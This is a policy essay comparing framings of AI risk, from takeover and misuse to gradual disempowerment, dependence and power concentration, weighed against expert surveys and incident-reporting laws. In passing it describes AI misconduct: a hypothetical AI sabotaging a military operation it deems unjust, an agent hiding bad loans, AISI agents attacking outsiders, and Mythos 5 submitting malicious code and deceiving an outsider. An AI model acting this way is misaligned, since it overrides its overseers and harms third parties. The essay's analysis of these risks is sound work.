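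In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call the group whose goals an AI serves its "alignment target". Everyone outside the target is at risk, because nothing limits how badly the AI may treat them. Alignment need not make misuse easier in principle, since the target could include everyone with a moral claim. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques plausibly do make it easier in practice. Training a model to be helpful also makes it more helpful to criminals, and a little further training can cheaply remove its refusals.

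The table gives a rough judgement of how much of each danger would remain if developers achieved each kind of alignment. It lists gradual disempowerment separately from the competition that may cause it.

| Danger | AI obeys its operator | AI serves its user's lasting interests | AI serves humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Mostly gone | Mostly gone | Mostly gone, but AI may overrule people |
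| Harmful human decisions | Remains | Remains for people other than the user | Mostly gone |
| Competition between institutions | Remains | Smaller | Mostly gone if nearly all AI is like this |
| Gradual disempowerment | Remains for most people | Smaller | People may live well without being in charge |
| Dependence | Remains | Less loss of skill; outages remain | Less loss of skill; outages remain |
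| Concentration of power | Grows | Remains | Mostly gone if nobody can retrain the AI |

Any kind of alignment would greatly reduce the danger of takeover by the systems that have it, but not by other systems. An AI that served humanity might look rogue to the person giving it orders. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI of exemplary character that judges a military operation unjust and sabotages it. The president then replaces it with a competitor's model that simply follows instructions.

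Obedience does little to prevent harm from bad human decisions. If a bank's managers tell a lending agent to keep recorded losses low, an obedient agent may hide bad loans. An agent that cared about the managers' lasting interests might warn them that hiding the loans would lead to a scandal, but it would have no reason of its own to care about loan applicants.

In the two-firm game about human review, an AI that served only its own firm would still drop review, because the firm would get 5 instead of 3 if its rival kept review and 2 instead of 1 if its rival dropped it. The danger would shrink, though, because the AI could help the firms reach an enforceable agreement. An AI that counted both firms' results equally would keep review if the rival dropped it, since the total would be 6 instead of 4. If the rival kept it, the total would be 6 either way, so even slight concern for the customers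 would be enough to make the AI keep review. But firms choose which AI to buy, and an AI that serves only its own firm earns that firm more.

Even if AI obeyed its owners, institutions would no longer need people. AIs that represent individual people might help, but one of Kulveit's co-authors doubts that they would be enough. In a comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he compares people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a growing city. Some humans sincerely represent the monkeys, but they can't earn as much as humans who work for themselves. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then they run out of money paying rent.

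Dependence on AI is the danger that alignment would reduce least. An AI that cared about a programmer's long-term interests might insist on explaining its code so that the programmer kept learning. But even a well-intentioned AI could break down, or a government could order its developer to withdraw it.

AI that obeys its owners would increase the danger of a coup, because past coups have failed when people disobeyed. In 1991 the commanders of the Soviet Alpha Group refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering, and the coup collapsed. MacAskill and Davidson show why requiring AI to follow the law might not be enough. In their example, a general asks an AI to build a new regiment that is loyal only to him and able to break the law. The AI follows the law itself, but nothing forbids it from creating other AIs that don't, so it does as he asks.

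An AI that served humanity would refuse harmful orders from its owners, but somebody would have to decide what serving humanity means, and whoever did so would gain a great deal of power. MacAskill and Davidson suggest "compromise alignment", in which a broad coalition of powerful groups agrees in advance on how AI should behave, ideally in a way that outsiders can verify. This could reassure rival governments that one country's AI would not depose the leaders of another. But the coalition might well neglect people with no bargaining power.

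### Whether handing over decisions is bad

Kulveit and his co-authors mostly treat handing decisions to AI as a loss. Davidson thinks it could be a great improvement if the AI were well aligned, and that refusing to hand over control could then be "a grave mistake". He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares leaving big decisions to them with leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old.

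People already let surgeons and pilots make decisions for them without feeling that they have lost control of their lives. *Who's in Charge?* likewise distinguishes disempowerment from deference. But a patient can ask for a second opinion, and a government can take away a pilot's licence. Decisions about a whole society are harder to hand over safely, because the system that makes them may also affect people's ability to object.

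*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three kinds of disempowerment that Bales (2024) identified. AI systems might dominate people, undermine their ability to get what they want, or take the main role in deciding humanity's future. An AI that served humanity would avoid the first two, but it might still decide the future for people. Whether this would be bad depends partly on whether people value governing themselves or only want to be governed well. Someone who would rather live under a mediocre elected government than an excellent unelected one has a reason to object even to an AI that served humanity perfectly.

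Another practical difficulty is that people change their minds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI shares people's present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it follows those goals as they change. A statically aligned AI given control of Britain's laws in 1850 might still be denying women the vote. Dynamic alignment avoids this problem, but it lets a malicious operator carry out longer and more complicated plans.

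One commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that an AI that truly accepted correction would be like prosthetic legs, which extend what a person can do, while an independent AI would be more like someone carrying that person in a sedan chair. Handing over decisions seems much safer with the first kind of AI, as long as people can still tell when to correct it and have the practical ability to do so, not just the formal right.

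Davidson's argument for handing over control applies once there is strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned, but competition could lead companies and governments to hand over control before then. He also suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, when people will understand it better and can ask AI for help. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this could work as a backup plan, but fears that people will first take steps they can't reverse, such as making extremely capable AI available to everyone.

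### What evidence would help

The most useful evidence would come from heavily automated firms. Researchers could check whether owners can still make a company pay out its profits, change its aims or slow down, and how much business it loses when they do. Orders that go against the AI's advice would be a better test than how often owners approve its decisions, because people may approve decisions they don't understand. If such orders work and the company loses little business, Christiano and Davidson are probably right about owners. If owners stop giving them because the company would fall too far behind, that would support Critch and Kulveit.

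It also matters whether human control sets a firm back once or slows its growth permanently. Suppose two firms start at the same size and control permanently lowers one firm's growth rate by 10%. When its rival has grown 1,000-fold, the slower firm has grown about 500-fold and is half the rival's size. By the time the rival has grown a million-fold, the slower firm is a quarter of its size. If control instead reduced the firm's size by 10% once and left its growth rate unchanged, the firm would stay at nine-tenths of its rival's size. A single year's figure, such as what OpenAI spent on monitoring in 2026, isn't enough to tell which of these is happening.

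Kulveit's co-author is also unsure whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. In an arms race, AI diplomats might find a settlement that humans had missed. They might also rush to make irreversible threats, or the weaker side might reject a complicated deal for fear of later losing power under it. Experiments could give AI negotiators of different abilities the same arms-race scenario and compare how often they reach agreements that hold.

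Some of the evidence about governments is in rules and contracts that officials can publish now. These could state whose instructions a government's AI follows when the president, the legislature and the courts disagree, and who has authority to retrain it.

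## What difference the choice of framing makes

Evidence about who really controls automated firms and governments will take years to collect, but governments have to decide which dangers to prepare for before then. Some critics think the framing of AI as an extinction risk has already distorted that decision. They argue that it makes AI companies look powerful and draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

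### Whose interests talk of extinction serves

James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025) that once people accept superintelligence as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it, and so leave the future to a small group of technologists.

In March 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied that harms such as worker exploitation and the concentration of power were already happening, and came from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. An editorial in *Nature* that June argued that if AI looks all-powerful, countries race to get it, investors put in more money, and the case for regulating the industry gets weaker.

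OpenAI's conduct in 2023 gave the critics some support. In May, Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models, and two weeks later he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act that would have applied to its own products. This is how a company would behave if it preferred rules about future dangers to rules about present products. But all kinds of companies lobby against rules that cost them money, so the lobbying doesn't show that Altman's warning was insincere.

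Many people who warn of extinction have no stake in AI companies, or gave one up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the next year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. Stuart Russell works at a university. Such people can still have interests, since a researcher can build a career on extinction risk as easily as on algorithmic bias, but they don't profit when a model looks frighteningly capable.

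The remedy someone proposes is a better guide than their framing to whose interests a warning serves, though a warning that serves someone's interests may still be true. Expensive licences could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors, whereas the halt MIRI wants would stop both companies from developing their most valuable future products. Marc Andreessen's view that regulation is the enemy suits investors at least as well as any warning of catastrophe does.

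### Does it distract people?

The charge of distraction is easier to test, because if it is true, people who hear about extinction should worry less about other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits. They then asked how worried people were about different risks.

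Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, which is that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms.

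However, people answering a questionnaire can call every risk serious, while legislatures and regulators have to choose among risks because their time and staff are limited. The experiments also showed people only a few headlines, which is a much weaker treatment than years of news coverage. The critics are mostly concerned about what governments and funders do, which the experiments did not measure.

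Examples from government are mixed on whether concern about catastrophe displaces attention to present harms. In autumn 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Two weeks later he signed another on companion chatbots, which requires their operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The legislature's concern about catastrophe evidently did not stop it from dealing with a present harm. In Britain, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That looks more like displacement, although the new priorities were mostly crime and weapons, and politics may explain the change better than fear of extinction does.

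A stronger test would track how much money and parliamentary time went to each kind of harm, and compare countries where warnings of extinction became prominent at different times.

### How experts rate the dangers

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which dangers they consider worst. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can change their answers after seeing the others' anonymous answers and reasons. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

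The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risk, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

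Five of the 24 risks correspond fairly closely to the dangers that people with different framings stress.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5), no new measures | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 3.44 or lower | about 17% | 9% |
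| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Loss of human agency | 3.44 or lower | at least 5% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities", the risk at the top of the table, fits more than one framing. The researchers meant abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or failure. An expert who fears terrorists and one who fears an AI takeover could both rate it highly. "Competitive dynamics" is defined as a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, so it is mainly a cause of other harms. Adding its 16.6% to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would count some of the same disasters twice.

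The differences between the main risks are also small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics. These figures give no good reason to rank one above the other.

Commercial interest probably doesn't explain such high figures. Only nine of the experts said they worked for a leading AI company, while 102 worked at universities. But the experts may have been unusually worried for other reasons. Some nominated themselves, and people who study a risk may take it more seriously than outsiders do.

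### What the ratings can't show

The 17% figure for AI pursuing its own goals includes harms much smaller than an AI takeover, so it is not the probability that experts assign to a takeover. The researchers counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused at least $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage in 2005. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues' definition also treats permanent authoritarian rule as equivalent to a million deaths, which they concede may understate its severity.

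An average can also hide disagreement. If half of a panel gives a risk 1% and the other half gives it 33%, the average is 17%, which nobody on the panel believes. Saeri and colleagues found sharp disagreement about how likely catastrophe was, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, where there is little history to draw on. Some experts who commented on AI pursuing its own goals thought the harm could be sudden and catastrophic. Another thought that any harm would come from human values in the model, because AI has no goals of its own. The rivalry framing and the view of AI as a technology under human direction differ on this same point, but a single average combines estimates from both sides.

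Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each row of the table reflects a different group of people. About 125 claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals, but only 68 in competitive dynamics. If people who study misalignment are more pessimistic by temperament than people who study competition, that would explain part of the difference between their ratings.

One question avoided this problem by letting all the experts choose up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, so even the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. An expert whose list included unequal performance across groups explained that such risks "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". Specialists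 who have to choose still disagree about whether to put present or future harms first.

The ratings are least informative about slow dangers. Five years is a short time for institutions to stop needing people or for a generation of loan officers to retire. The severity scale also makes a cyberattack easier to imagine than a gradual loss of influence. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. People who fear dependence can reasonably argue that the scale did not capture what worries them.

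The effect of mitigation is harder to interpret. Pragmatic measures reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition by about 10 percentage points and from power centralisation by about 7, although the two started at similar levels. One expert thought centralised power persists because the developers of AI are also best placed to profit from it. Competition may look easier to fix partly because of how the researchers worded the scenario. It assumes that governments and companies are all making sensible efforts, which means they have already overcome some of the pressure not to.

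The experts also answered before the incidents of 2026, and might rate misalignment differently now.

### Who should act

The experts agreed much more about who should deal with the dangers. For nearly all 24 risks, they gave high responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that make the rules. Someone who fears a takeover and someone who fears discrimination would therefore apparently look to the same groups for action. The experts considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible.

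This agreement is partly a result of how the question was asked. Saeri and colleagues used a single rating to cover who ought to act, who is able to, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. Someone who sees AI as a tool may hold developers responsible because they made the harmful choices, while someone who expects misaligned AI may do so because nobody else can inspect the model. Both would give the same rating but might want different laws, such as liability for past harm in the first case and testing before release in the second.

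Not everyone agreed even about the rating. One expert compared general-purpose AI to a knife and thought that holding the manufacturer more responsible than the attacker would only lead manufacturers to make blunt knives. The comparison works best for ordinary tools whose users know what they are doing, but badly for an agent that attacks a stranger when its user has asked it to solve an exercise.

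MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls for stronger safeguards, enforced rules, and international coordination. It also suggests competition policy and labour protections, because guardrails on models may do little about concentrated markets or the replacement of workers. These recommendations are reasonable, but they come from the research team. The 272 experts who supplied the study's ratings were not asked which measures would work.

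### Is the danger misuse or AI itself?

The disagreement about AI's own goals also appears in the study of the Lex Fridman podcast, *Why They Disagree*. In a version from December 2025, Koçak and colleagues sorted 518 disagreements about the causes of existential risk into 12 themes. Nearly half fell into three themes: the nature of the risk, how the technology will develop, and whether people can control it.

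Under the first theme, the guests disagreed about whether the risk comes from people misusing AI or from advanced AI itself. Koçak and colleagues trace this to a wider disagreement between "design" and "emergence". In the design view, AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate its behaviour, so a disaster means somebody designed or used it badly. People who hold the emergence view expect training to produce abilities and failures that nobody foresaw. Optimists tend towards the design view and pessimists towards the emergence view.

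In a later version of the study, which covers episodes up to March 2026, the most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The second most common was that technology is developing faster than people can oversee it, which someone could believe without expecting AI to have goals of its own. Ten optimists saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. A smaller group argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because people designed it and it did not evolve.

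The shares are only rough estimates. Moral disagreements made up 1.23% of the root disagreements about existential risk in the December version and 11.1% in the later one, which used more episodes and revised categories. But disagreements about causes and forecasts made up about two-thirds in both versions. The critics of extinction talk may be an exception, since part of their complaint is about whose suffering matters most, and a technology podcast is an unlikely place to hear it.

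Koçak and colleagues think evidence can do little to settle whether the danger is misuse or AI itself, because the two sides start from different views of the world. This seems too pessimistic. When AISI's agents attacked outsiders, the researchers could check whether anyone had told the agents to and whether better instructions would have stopped them. The answers supported both sides, because nobody had ordered the attacks but people had left the internet connection open. More cases like this could show how often each kind of cause matters, even if they never show which is more fundamental.

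People who disagree about what AI is can still learn together whether a policy works, because some questions are easier to test, such as what effect a regulation has and whether people could contain a catastrophe.

### Measures that most people could support

Outside audits, transparency and incident reporting appeal to people with almost any framing because they all need information about AI companies, but they would look for different things. An auditor who fears takeover would test a model for hidden goals. One who fears a coup would also read the logs of what the chief executive asked the model to do. Someone worried about competition would check which safety checks the company had recently dropped, and someone worried about dependence would ask its customers to work without AI for a day.

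Incident reporting depends even more on definitions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or evading control.

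This definition fits the rivalry framing and the fear of misuse. It would not cover a bloodless coup, or the slow accumulation of smaller harms that Kasirzadeh describes, in which no single incident would be large enough. Mythos 5's submission of malicious code to an open-source project would probably not have been reportable either. Nobody was hurt, and the law's clause on deception covers models that deceive their own developer, while Mythos 5 deceived an outsider.

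The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. Its definition includes a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A lending system that discriminated against thousands of applicants could count, and so could a failure that left hospitals unable to work. But a broader definition produces more reports, and an agency with few staff might miss an important one. California could widen its definition slightly, with little downside, by including any unauthorised action that an AI takes against outsiders, whether or not the action does serious harm.

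California's penalties are also small for these companies, at no more than $1 million per violation. A delay of a few weeks could cost a leading laboratory far more, so the penalty alone would not deter it, just as the smallest fines did not deter firms in the two-firm game. The law probably works mainly through publicity.

### Restricting advanced AI to a few projects

The framings conflict most over how many organisations should be allowed to build the most advanced AI. One or two closely supervised projects would have less reason to race than twenty and would be easier to inspect and guard, but they would also make it easier for a small group to seize power.

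Invented numbers can show how much depends on framing here. Suppose a government is choosing between one supervised project and five competing ones.

| Chance of disaster | One supervised project | Five competing projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover or mass misuse | 4% | 10% |
| A small group seizes power | 6% | 2% |
| Total | 10% | 12% |

On these figures the single project is slightly safer. Now suppose a second adviser accepts the first row but thinks a seizure of power is twice as likely in both cases. The totals become 16% for the single project and 14% for five, so this adviser recommends competition. Both advisers think both dangers are real, and they give the same estimates for the first. They reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the size of the second. In the table, restricting development to a single project reduces the first danger by 6 percentage points and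 increases the second by 4, so anyone who thinks the second is more than one and a half times as likely as the table shows should favor competition.

The Delphi ratings don't show which adviser is right. Experts estimated that, if pragmatic measures were taken, dangerous capabilities would have a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and power centralisation an 11% chance. The government needs to know how these figures would change if only one project existed, which the experts did not estimate.

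The government may be able to improve the options instead. If the single project is supervised by several institutions that can block each other's decisions, the 6% might fall to 3%, and both advisers would then judge the single project safer. Requiring the five projects to share information about accidents might reduce their 10%. People with different framings could usefully work on such details before arguing about the number of projects.

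### The proposals of 2026

Several measures that companies and governments proposed or adopted in 2026 involve the same conflict, though less severely.

| Measure | Dangers it could reduce | Dangers it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| California's safety plans and incident reports | Takeover, misuse | Few, though harms outside the definition may get less attention |
| Public agencies or licensed testers who can block a model (Amodei) | Takeover, misuse, competition | Concentration of power, if one authority controls the licences |
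| A shared limit on how capable models may become (OpenAI) | Takeover, competition | Concentration of power, if it protects the present leaders |
| Early access to Mythos Preview for chosen companies (Anthropic) | Misuse | Concentration of power |

Amodei's proposal would remove some of the advantage of skipping safety tests, since a company that skipped them could not release its model. People who fear a takeover and people who fear a race should both like this. But a government could use the power to block releases for its own purposes. It could approve models from friendly companies and delay the others, or keep a blocked model for its own use. As with the order that removed Fable 5, outsiders might learn little about the government's reasons. Requiring the government to publish its reasons, meet a deadline for each decision and allow appeals to a court would reduce this danger without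 weakening the safety tests.

A shared limit on capability would give safety researchers time to improve monitoring, and hospitals and water companies time to repair old software. It would do much less about dependence on AI or the replacement of workers, because companies could keep installing the models they already have. A bank, for example, could replace its loan officers without a superintelligence. Someone who mainly fears gradual disempowerment would therefore want to limit what institutions hand over to AI, as well as the models themselves.

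Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is easiest to defend as a temporary measure. One objection is that a single company chose who would be protected, and this becomes more serious the longer the restriction lasts.

None of these measures deals directly with dependence. A regulator could require hospitals and banks to switch off their AI for a day now and then. This would hardly interfere with the other measures, but a government that thinks of AI risk only as a contest with machines is likely to neglect it.

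### When to lift the restrictions

People who support the same measure today may disagree about when to end it. Pachocki's proposed limit would last until developers can monitor AI well enough. Someone who fears an AI takeover would see reliable monitoring and obedient models as good reasons to lift the limit, but someone who fears a coup might see this as the most dangerous time to lift it, because a leader could then count on AI to obey.

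An agreement on limits could require developers to show that they can detect misaligned behaviour, and also that no single person can command the most capable systems or secretly change whom they obey. Checking the second condition would add little work for an auditor already inside the laboratory. Negotiators who thought of the danger only as humans against machines would have no reason to ask for it.
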